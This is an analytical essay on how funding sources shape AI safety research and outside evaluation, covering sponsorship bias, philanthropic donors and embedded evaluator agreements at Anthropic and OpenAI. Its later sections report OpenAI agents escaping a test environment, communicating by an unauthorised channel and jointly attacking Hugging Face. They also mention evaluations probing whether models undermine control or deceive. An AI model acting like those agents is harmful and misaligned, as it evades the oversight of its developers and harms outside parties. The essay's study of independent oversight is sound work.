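A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 other studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would. The figure for harms comes from only four papers, and the interval is so wide that sponsorship might make harm results look better, worse or no different. The last row suggests that sponsored studies were more likely to draw conclusions their data didn't support.

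The sponsored studies were about as good as the others on most standard measures of method, and better at blinding, which means hiding from patients and doctors who is getting which treatment. So bad methods don't explain the difference, at least not the kind that reviewers normally check.

Heres and colleagues (2006) looked at trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. In nine out of ten company-sponsored trials, the overall result favoured the sponsor's own drug. The paper's title shows the contradiction: *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. A company might get better results honestly by testing only drugs that are likely to work, but that can't explain this pattern. A sponsor can get a favourable result without faking any data, for example by giving the rival drug at a poor dose.

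A developer that sponsors a comparison of AI safeguards could bias the result in similar ways, by suggesting tasks its own model handles well or running the rival's model with less compute. The drug evidence applies most directly to studies like this, which evaluate the sponsor's own product. It is much less relevant to a grant for game theory, since no particular theorem would help OpenAI sell ChatGPT.

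### Whether sponsors change the questions

A sponsor can also influence research by choosing what people study, without altering any result. In January 1954, American cigarette companies promised to fund research on tobacco and health. The body they set up, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, gave scientists more than $250 million before the companies closed it as part of the 1998 legal settlements. Respected scientists on its advisory board reviewed the grant applications, and many of the grantees did good work.

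The historian Allan Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, describes how the programme favoured basic research on cancer and its other possible causes over direct questions about smoking. The companies then cited this research as proof that scientists hadn't settled whether smoking was harmful. Yet when Cummings and colleagues (1991) surveyed scientists with council funding, most believed that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal diseases. The companies didn't need these scientists to deny the harms of smoking, as long as they studied other subjects.

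The tobacco industry also supported people who denied that smoke was harmful. Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Among authors with ties to the industry, 94 percent concluded that it wasn't harmful, compared with 13 percent of other authors. Checking the quality of each study might expose this second kind of influence, but it wouldn't find fault with a sound study of cancer genetics that the council chose to fund because it wasn't about cigarettes.

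Tobacco is an extreme case because the companies were hiding a danger they knew about. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri et al., 2018), a review of 36 studies, found milder cases in several fields, where companies tend to fund research on products and activities that can be sold. In nutrition, for instance, a company is more likely to fund research on an ingredient than on eating less.

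There are signs of a similar pattern in AI. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six American universities. It found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, with less attention to what happens afterwards. It also found large gaps in research on persuasive and addictive features, misinformation, and the use of AI in medicine and finance. People are now suing developers over several of these subjects.

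The study covers papers that company employees wrote, not research that companies paid outsiders to do, so it doesn't measure the effect of gifts. The companies may also have concentrated on alignment because they think it is the most important problem. Whatever their reasons, outside researchers who depend on them for money are less likely to study what the companies neglect.

Some grants openly start from the sponsor's questions. In August 2026 OpenAI announced money for 14 independent projects on economic opportunity and resilience. According to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the projects are meant to test, challenge and build on policy proposals the company had published in April. A grantee may conclude that one of these proposals is bad, but is less likely to spend the grant studying a policy OpenAI left out, such as a levy on the company's revenue.

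The Alignment Project does better here because a government institute wrote its list of subjects. But the list is about alignment, and OpenAI chose to support it instead of, say, an independent fund for research on teenagers and chatbots. A sponsor can affect the balance of a field by choosing which fund to join, even if it never speaks to the reviewers.

### Models and data that only developers have

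Developers can reply that outside researchers need them. A university can't train a frontier model, look inside Claude without Anthropic's permission, or read a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. On this view, researchers have to accept company involvement to do the research at all.

Orben and Matias (2025) see researchers' dependence on technology companies as the problem. In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, they argue that these companies leave much of the research on their products' safety to universities and charities, which have far less money, while restricting the data those researchers need. By the time the evidence is good enough to act on, the companies have often changed the product. They propose accepting lower standards of evidence for some early decisions and keeping public registers of suspected harms, as regulators already do for chemicals and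 medicines.

Meta's study of the 2020 American election shows the limits of good safeguards when a company controls the data. Meta worked with outside academics to change what some users saw on Facebook and Instagram and measure the effect on those users' politics. The academics took no money from Meta, registered their plans before seeing results, and had the final say over the content of the main papers, but Meta's employees handled the raw data.

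In *Independence by permission* (2023), Michael Wagner, a professor whom the project had invited to observe it, wrote that the results were trustworthy. He didn't recommend the arrangement as a model, though, because the academics could only ask about what Meta told them existed. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later pointed out that during one of the experiments, Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced misinformation in its ordinary news feed. The researchers were using that feed for comparison, so the company's decisions could affect the result without anyone falsifying anything.

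Other safeguards have had more direct tests, with mixed results. Disclosure is the cheapest, but it can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers, some of whom earned more if the guess was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure can also make readers distrust good work. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) found that doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug when they thought a company had funded its trial, even if the trial was rigorous.

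Registering a study's main question in advance looks more promising. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit. Afterwards, when researchers had to register their trials in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop. It does make it much harder to choose the most flattering result after a trial is over, but it doesn't prevent a sponsor from choosing a convenient question in the first place.

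That requires someone other than the company to choose the questions or the researchers. In the Gujarat experiment, a version of this arrangement led pollution auditors to report more honestly. The Health Effects Institute has used independent committees for decades, though without a comparison group. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on grants for AI research, so the case for The Alignment Project's selection process rests on evidence from these other fields.

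Researchers can use a developer's models without letting the developer choose their research. OpenAI could give a public institute $50 million worth of compute and deep access to a model, and let the institute decide who used them. It could also provide five years of funding in advance, so that researchers who published an embarrassing result in the second year would still have jobs in the third. OpenAI would lose some control over its secrets and its reputation, and it might insist on security checks before giving anyone access. Those checks should guard against theft and misuse without preventing the institute from studying things that would merely make OpenAI look bad.

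## Independent donors and where their money comes from

Independent donors are people and foundations that neither run an AI developer nor give money on its behalf. If an independent donor pays a university team to study ChatGPT, OpenAI can refuse the team special access but can't cut off its funding. However, several of the largest independent donors have invested in AI companies, and charities expect much of their new money to come from people who work at Anthropic or OpenAI.

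### How a grant reaches a researcher

The largest independent funder is Coefficient Giving, which grew out of the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Observer, their foundation, Good Ventures, holds about $10 billion and pays for the grants, while Coefficient researches and recommends them. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that the couple built a separate organisation instead of hiring their own staff so that other donors could use its research.

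Suppose three researchers want $1.5 million over two years to test whether AI agents hide their mistakes. They might answer a public call for proposals, or someone at Coefficient who knows their work might invite them to apply. A staff member reviews the plan and budget, asks other experts about the team, and writes a recommendation. If senior colleagues approve it, Good Ventures or another donor sends the money. Coefficient lists many of its grants in a public database. The researchers tell Coefficient how they are spending the money and publish their findings themselves.

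Hardly anyone else has a say. A team that Coefficient turns down can reapply, but it can't appeal to an outside body. A member of the public who thinks the money should go to hospital cyber defence can only write to Coefficient. A state attorney general can act if a charity misuses its funds, but not if it just funds the wrong research.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several advisers to each estimate how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant, and software combines the estimates into a suggested list of grants. The fund designed this system so that an applicant with one enthusiastic adviser can get money even if the others are doubtful. The donors make the final decision.

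Some donors reveal much less. Observer reports that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's $1 billion foundation accepts no applications and relies largely on referrals from his network. The foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife, Lori, made $126 million in grants in 2024. About $82 million of that went to a donor-advised fund, a charity that holds donors' money and makes grants on their advice. The fund's public filings don't show where the Huangs' money went next.

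### The main funders

Coefficient directed more than $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its chief executive, Alexander Berger, in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). These sums cover every cause it supports, including vaccines and farm animal welfare. In 2026 it committed up to $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment research, in its largest grant yet for technical AI safety.

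| Funder | Recent amount | Aim | Main donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | On track for $2 billion in 2026, for all causes | Reduce catastrophic risks from AI, among many other goals | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $34 million in its 2025 round, mostly for AI | Help humanity survive and flourish in the long term | Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn |
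| Schmidt Sciences | $125 million over five years for its AI2050 fellowships; $10 million for safety science in 2025 | Support useful AI research that is hard to fund, and better ways to test AI systems | Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years, announced in 2025 | Give people more say over AI in work, education, culture, democracy and security | Ten foundations, including MacArthur and Omidyar Network |

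Humanity AI plans to spend about $100 million a year, roughly three times as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The amounts aren't directly comparable, because some of Humanity AI's grants, such as one to help musicians deal with AI, don't fund AI safety research in the sense used here. Total giving is uncertain. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety.

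### Work that companies avoid

Independent donors can fund criticism of AI companies, which the companies themselves have little reason to fund. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, has supported antitrust lawsuits against Google. Omidyar Network also helped petition California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025).

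Grants can also help researchers turn down commercial money. A venture capitalist offered to raise $100 million for EleutherAI if it gave up its charitable status. EleutherAI refused, although the offer was more than 30 times its annual budget. Its director, Stella Biderman, told the Chronicle that the public needs experts with no financial interest in AI's commercial success. Grants from Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network helped make the refusal possible, though EleutherAI also took money from two AI companies.

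Donors can move earlier than governments. Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015, eight years before Britain set up its institute. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger argues that donors can build expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators can later hire the people who have it. His example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following July, OpenAI asked Redwood to help analyse what had happened. Berger says Redwood would not exist without philanthropy. He is judging his own organisation's grants, but it's hard to think of a company or government agency that would have paid for Redwood's early work.

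Donors have also helped to create the companies they worry about. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and received about $137 million in donations in its first four years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017. Campos and Schiff describe an earlier case in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was among the first to warn of extinction from AI, introduced DeepMind's founders to MIRI's main donor, Peter Thiel. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. Early donors have more influence over a new field but know less about what their money will lead to.

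### Dependence on a few people

Coefficient's commitment to Resolution equals at least a quarter of what Western donors give to AI safety in a year, even on ChinaTalk's highest estimate. Resolution may spend the money over several years, but a single organisation decided to give it. Coefficient has acknowledged that it holds "a concentrated share" of the field's funding and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, which covers the politics of AI.

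The field suddenly lost a large donor in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, later went to prison for fraud. Its Future Fund had promised money to many groups working on AI safety and related causes. Some never received it, and others faced demands to return what they had been paid. A group that relied on the Future Fund alone could have had to close, while one with five equal funders might have survived the loss by cutting back.

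Many of these donors also think alike. Much of the field grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money, and out of online communities devoted to rational thinking. Campos and Schiff note that critics have called AI safety a "near-monoculture". If researchers and funders all wrongly assume, for example, that AI will improve in one sudden leap, many projects could fail for the same reason. A funder from a different background might notice the mistake.

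This makes it hard for outsiders to interpret a refusal. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, and has accused Coefficient of not funding the group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. But Coefficient may doubt that her campaign will work. If the field had twenty large funders, Elmore could apply elsewhere, and Coefficient's reasons would matter much less.

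Berger argues that philanthropy is right for causes that have a strong ethical argument but can't win a majority of voters or attract paying customers. AI safety was that kind of cause in 2015. But Reich's worry about unaccountable private power also applies, since voters who wanted less alignment research and more work on how chatbots affect children couldn't make Good Ventures change its grants. The problem was small when donors spent a few million dollars on a subject hardly anyone else cared about, but it will be much larger if they spend billions and their former grantees write the regulations.

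### What a short grant can't sustain

A two-year grant can pay for a good study, but developers keep updating their models long after the study ends. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) examines what happens to evaluators who depend on temporary resources. It covers twelve African projects. Most tested AI models, often on African languages, and two assessed other people's evaluations or evidence. For each project, the paper records who designed the work and who controlled the computers, data, money and access to models.

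All twelve projects relied on time-limited resources. IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages, used computing time from five short-term sources, each of which required a separate application. No project documented having all three of a permanent team, dedicated compute and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's AI Safety Institute had the team and the mandate, but no documented compute of its own.

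Grants still gave researchers more freedom than help from companies did. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used a Hewlett Foundation grant to pay for its computing and kept control of its design, data and publications. Adan and colleagues rated its independence as high, as they did for only one other project, SAfriSenti in South Africa, which used its institution's hardware and relied on volunteers to label data. Teams that depended on free credits from technology companies had only partial independence, even when they designed the tests themselves, because they couldn't count on getting the credits again.

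But if a developer releases a new version of its model a month after Sunbird's grant ends, the team may have no money to repeat its tests. By the time another grant arrives, the people who knew how to run them may have found other jobs. Adan and colleagues therefore want funders to support institutions for several years instead of one project at a time, and to give them dedicated compute and control over their priorities.

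Twelve projects are too few to prove a general rule, and the researchers found them by searching public documents, so they may have missed others. The study also counts the ability to repeat tests as part of independence, so teams with secure resources score higher partly by definition. But continuity is a problem under any definition, because an evaluator in London or Berkeley also needs to test the next model, and a two-year grant won't pay for tests in the third year.

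### Fortunes that depend on AI

Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. The Associated Press reports that in 2025 he and Tuna transferred their stake to a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. A rise in Anthropic's shares now gives the nonprofit more to spend. The couple's spokesperson didn't name the nonprofit, and without knowing which one it is or what it funds, outsiders can't tell whether any group that examines Anthropic depends on those shares.

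Other funders in the table have similar connections. When Anthropic announced its first large investment round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Moskovitz and Schmidt among the others. Omidyar Network took a stake in Anthropic in 2024, with the stated aim of keeping the company to its ethical commitments. It has also supported critics of two companies, Google and OpenAI, which both compete with Anthropic. That doesn't show that Omidyar Network had financial reasons for supporting those critics, and both companies had done things worth questioning, but a funder with no stake in Anthropic would face less suspicion.

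Anthropic's seven founders may soon have far more to give than any of these donors. They have all pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer put the pledge at about $38 billion in March 2026, based on the company's value at the time. By October it was worth nearly $80 billion, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At the price of Anthropic's November stock market listing, it was worth $112 billion. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports that the shares fell below that price within a week.

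Anthropic's filing for the listing describes the founders' pledge as voluntary and revocable, so a founder could legally withdraw it. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few earlier technology executives "actually managed to empty the safe." The founders also haven't promised any particular share of the money to AI safety.

Anthropic employees have also made pledges, and the company adds up to three dollars' worth of shares for every dollar's worth an employee gives. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that Anthropic's contribution could reach $53 billion. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

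The matching scheme makes it harder to say which gifts are independent. If a long-serving engineer gives $100,000 to a research group and Anthropic adds $300,000, three-quarters of the money comes from the company being studied. But the engineer chooses the recipient, and Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees with different opinions, so the company has much less control than it would over a grant it awarded directly.

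Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors spent 10 percent of that a year, Berger told Smith, they would give roughly $40 billion annually, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. These figures are projections from share prices rather than donors' plans, and Berger says nobody knows how much of the money will go through Coefficient. Most of it will probably go to causes other than AI safety, but even 1 percent of the annual giving would be $400 million, about as much as the whole field in the West may receive now.

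### When scrutiny depends on share prices

Suppose a nonprofit tests frontier models on a budget of $10 million a year, half of it from Anthropic employees who each give a fixed number of shares every year. The nonprofit finds a serious flaw in Claude, and Anthropic's shares fall by 10 percent as a result. The same gifts are then worth $500,000 less, which would have paid several salaries. The nonprofit loses this money because it did its job well, even though no donor has complained or threatened to leave.

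A crash for unrelated reasons would do more damage, because safety work could shrink inside and outside the company at the same time. If the shares fell by 60 percent, the nonprofit would lose $3 million, perhaps just as Anthropic was cutting its own safety staff to save money. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, calls independent scrutiny a derivative of AI valuations, meaning that its budget rises and falls with them.

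One advantage of the link is that when a developer grows and its models become more widely used, the people who check it have more money, much as they would under a levy on revenue. But a developer has to pay a levy even in a bad year, whereas a donor can wait for the share price to recover before giving.

The essay *ea as a moloch nobody chose* argues that funders capture an AI safety group that depends on wealth from Anthropic once the group could no longer survive reaching conclusions that threaten them, even if everyone involved is honest and no such conclusion has come up yet. This goes a little too far. A group with a year's savings and other donors can survive offending a major funder, and some researchers would publish anyway and look for new jobs. But the essay is right that good behaviour in easy years doesn't show what a group would do if its survival depended on keeping quiet.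 Groups may also soften their criticism without noticing, or become tougher on OpenAI than on Anthropic.

Diversification can reduce the financial risk. Donors, like the OpenAI Foundation, can sell shares and invest the money elsewhere. The nonprofit can also limit how much it accepts from people whose wealth comes from a company it tests. If that limit were 10 percent of its budget, a 60 percent fall in the company's shares would cost it $600,000 instead of $3 million. To apply the limit, it has to check where each donor's money originally came from. Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences are separate organisations, but major donors to all three have invested in Anthropic.

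An Anthropic shareholder who gives to a fund can limit their influence by recusing themselves from decisions about grants to groups that examine Anthropic or its competitors. The recipients may still know whose money it is, so recusal works better if the fund has many donors and commits the money for several years. Giving through Coefficient is the easiest way for an Anthropic employee to hand over the decision, but if thousands of employees did so, the field's largest funder would become even more dominant.

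Recipients can also set rules, but their policies vary. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while the research group Epoch AI accepts money from developers. In March, Transformer found no published policy from the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or MIRI on donations from developers' employees. Anthropic's safety policy says that outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Coefficient and now works at Anthropic, has pointed out that its employees could be a major source of donations to the kinds of nonprofits that might review it. A nonprofit that owns no Anthropic shares could appear to meet the rule while relying on donors who own many.

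### Small donors and the taxpayer's share

A donor with $5,000 can't replace Coefficient, but a thousand such donors could fund a $5 million research group that no single donor could close by withdrawing support. Small donors are also less likely to own a large stake in a developer. They have to choose between supporting research and supporting advocacy, such as campaigns for laws that would make developers pay for more safety work.

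The first argument for funding advocacy is that developers can ignore research unless a law requires them to act on it. Advocacy groups also have far less money than the companies they oppose. Eleven big technology companies spent more than $105 million lobbying the US government on all issues in 2025, while the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety spent $310,000. Private foundations face legal limits on funding lobbying that individuals don't. And a $5,000 gift to a research group may mostly save Coefficient $5,000 if Coefficient would otherwise have covered whatever the group still needed.

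However, lawmakers need research to know what to require. Illinois can order audits of frontier developers, but someone has to develop useful tests for the auditors to run. Lobbying can also fail completely, and small donors have difficulty telling which lobbyists are good.

Leicht argues in *The Flood* that political money can even do harm when it reaches too few groups, and too visibly, because it provokes opponents and makes politicians suspicious. One draft bill in Congress would have applied the toughest state rules on frontier AI nationwide, in exchange for overriding many other state AI laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against one of its sponsors. Leicht liked the draft and accepts that the groups had reasons to oppose it, but he complains that donors who wanted such a compromise had hardly anyone to fund. A small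 donor who agrees with the existing groups can support them now, while one who doesn't may do more good by funding research.

Taxes affect the choice too. Suppose an engineer in the United States with an income of $150,000 gives $5,000 to a research charity in 2026. She already itemises her deductions, listing them separately instead of taking the standard amount. Since 2026, donors like her can deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 0.5 percent of their income. Her threshold is $750, so she can deduct $4,250. This saves her $1,020 at her federal tax rate of 24 percent, so the gift costs her $3,980 and the government gives up the rest.

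Other taxpayers therefore cover about a fifth of a gift they didn't choose. If she took the standard deduction, she could deduct only $1,000 of the gift and would save $240. For people with the highest incomes, the saving can approach 35 percent. A donor who gives shares that have risen in value also avoids the tax on selling them, so the public can cover more than half of a gift from someone who joined an AI company early.

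Gifts to groups that mainly lobby aren't deductible, so the engineer can give $5,000 to the research charity or $3,980 to a lobbying group for the same personal cost. The lobbying group would have to do about 26 percent more good per dollar to be the better choice. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how much good either group does, so the tax saving shouldn't decide the choice. Some charities also campaign within legal limits, and gifts to them are deductible.

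### China without independent donors

China has skilled AI researchers and 539 billionaires, but its independent AI safety groups have almost no money, according to ChinaTalk. In 2023 Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies supplied 77 percent of the Chinese total, and most donations went to established causes such as health and education.

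Two laws from 2016 help explain this. The Charity Law allows private giving but places charity work "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China". The Overseas NGO Law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the security authorities, so Coefficient couldn't simply give $36 million to a Chinese equivalent of Redwood. Many Chinese nonprofits had previously received 80 to 90 percent of their funding from abroad, but within a few years they were getting about the same proportion from inside China.

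In China, AI safety research happens mostly at universities and institutions with government support. Shanghai AI Lab produces about a tenth of the Chinese papers in one database of frontier safety research, but it also builds AI models, so safety competes with other work for money and staff. China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes began in 2025 as a network of people who already worked elsewhere, without a separate budget or staff. A few companies try to sell safety services, which can fund tests that customers want but not research that has no buyer.

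Without independent donors, the main loss is work that neither the government nor a company wants yet. A graduate in San Francisco or London can join a small nonprofit and spend several years on an idea that most experts consider strange. ChinaTalk reports that a graduate in China who worries about AI usually has to find another job and work on safety as a hobby.

But more money wouldn't necessarily give China independent evaluators. Its government also limits what nonprofits may say and do, and even a group with a rich Chinese donor would need official approval to operate. The comparison is therefore better evidence about speculative research, which a donor could support without offending anyone, than about public criticism of a powerful company or ministry.

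## Who pays the outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate. Two came from METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models, and one from Redwood Research. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave them two days at its offices, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They published their findings in August.

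Donors paid for METR's share of this work. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, including OpenAI. Redwood could send a researcher partly because Coefficient Giving had granted it $36 million eight months earlier.

The visits themselves were cheap. Three people working for six days would cost about $43,000 at $600,000 per person a year, the 2023 survey's assumption for Anthropic's staff. Donors had contributed much more by employing these evaluators before anything went wrong, so that the evaluators already knew how to study misbehaving agents when OpenAI called.

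Time limited the investigators more than money did. According to METR's August report, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. To read them all on site, each of the three investigators would have had to read nearly 4,000 a day. They had AI agents do much of the reading, although they rated these agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". A bigger grant could have paid for more readers, but OpenAI decided how long investigators could stay.

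Mother Jones doubts that this investigation counts as a complete study, and the investigators acknowledged its limits, but the public still learned a good deal from it. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that the agents found an unauthorised way to talk to each other and that hundreds of them eventually joined the attack.

### Where METR's money comes from

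METR had $13.6 million in revenue and an operating budget of $8.2 million in 2025, according to Impala's database entry *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, though the figures may describe the 2024 tax year. In its *november 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked donors for about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main programmes, which measure what models can do, assess risks and study how to monitor AI agents. METR announced in August that it had raised $71 million in six months, nearly five times the $15 million it had asked for, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*.

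METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that fundraising limited her hiring because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. By autumn 2026, Business Standard reports, she had funding but was struggling to hire enough researchers. METR's website lists 25 technical staff.

METR's first large institutional grant came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding scheme housed at the conference organisation TED. METR said in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) that it would use the money to test how well AI systems can act on their own. Its supporters now include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts, employees of the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, which is publicly funded.

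METR's *Why donate?* rules out donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". "At the direction of" presumably covers an engineer who asks a donor-advised fund to send the money. METR used to be less strict. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. She listed this as one of METR's conflicting incentives. The stricter rule also protects METR's budget, at least partly, from a fall in the developers' share prices. It doesn't cover investors, and several of METR's funders have connections to people who invested in Anthropic.

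METR accepts free tokens from developers. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process, and developers charge customers by the token. In the critical essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argues that tokens are the main product these companies sell, that the tokens METR receives are worth millions of dollars, and that refusing cash while accepting tokens doesn't make METR independent.

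The objection depends on how METR uses the tokens. When a developer supplies tokens for a test of its own model, it pays part of the cost of checking the hazard it creates, in line with the polluter-pays principle. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering. Those tokens save it money, and a developer could stop supplying them. METR has raised $71 million, so it could probably afford to buy the tokens it uses for work unrelated to the supplier.

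### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR has worked inside Anthropic on two different sets of terms, one of which covered a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and reviewed data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Anthropic's own models therefore probably helped to examine the evidence about Anthropic.

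METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times, and readers can do little to narrow that range themselves. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. The evaluators write that they could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. They were allowed to say so, and they published a table of the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss.

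Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the evidence was commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. His argument is reasonable, though the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead. A government inspector could read the full evidence without publishing it, which would address both concerns.

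On the same day, METR, an unpaid evaluator that Anthropic had let in, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but it publicly disagreed with the company about a safety threshold. It thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by then.

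The other set of terms dates from 15 October and establishes the first embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* relays a TechCrunch report. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

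Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's reports. It can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged advice and details of model architecture. METR can describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. These terms are much better than those for the earlier study, which McCandlish says was separate. But it isn't clear how much of the evidence missing from that study would be published under them, because a company could describe much of its research as architecture.

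METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom at Anthropic. Groups in the middle tier see less but can publish without permission. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish anything.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo and Transluce have each publicly described their terms, so these can be compared with METR's terms at Anthropic.

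| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people; Amodei promised ongoing access | Six people for four months | Approved staff for six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages it | Employees OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
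| Publication | Anthropic can't block reports | Two public reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, such as customer data | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Apollo Research is studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work is an essential part of the deal. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, technical difficulty or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data just because it is embarrassing.

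Apollo also faces an unusual restriction on publishing what it learns in conversation. If an OpenAI engineer tells an evaluator over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also makes an employee's warning much less useful when no record supports it.

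Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of who pays. Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no payment, but OpenAI covers compute costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. From early December, Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's tests catch deception and similar behaviour, and its staff can read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce can request more access and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

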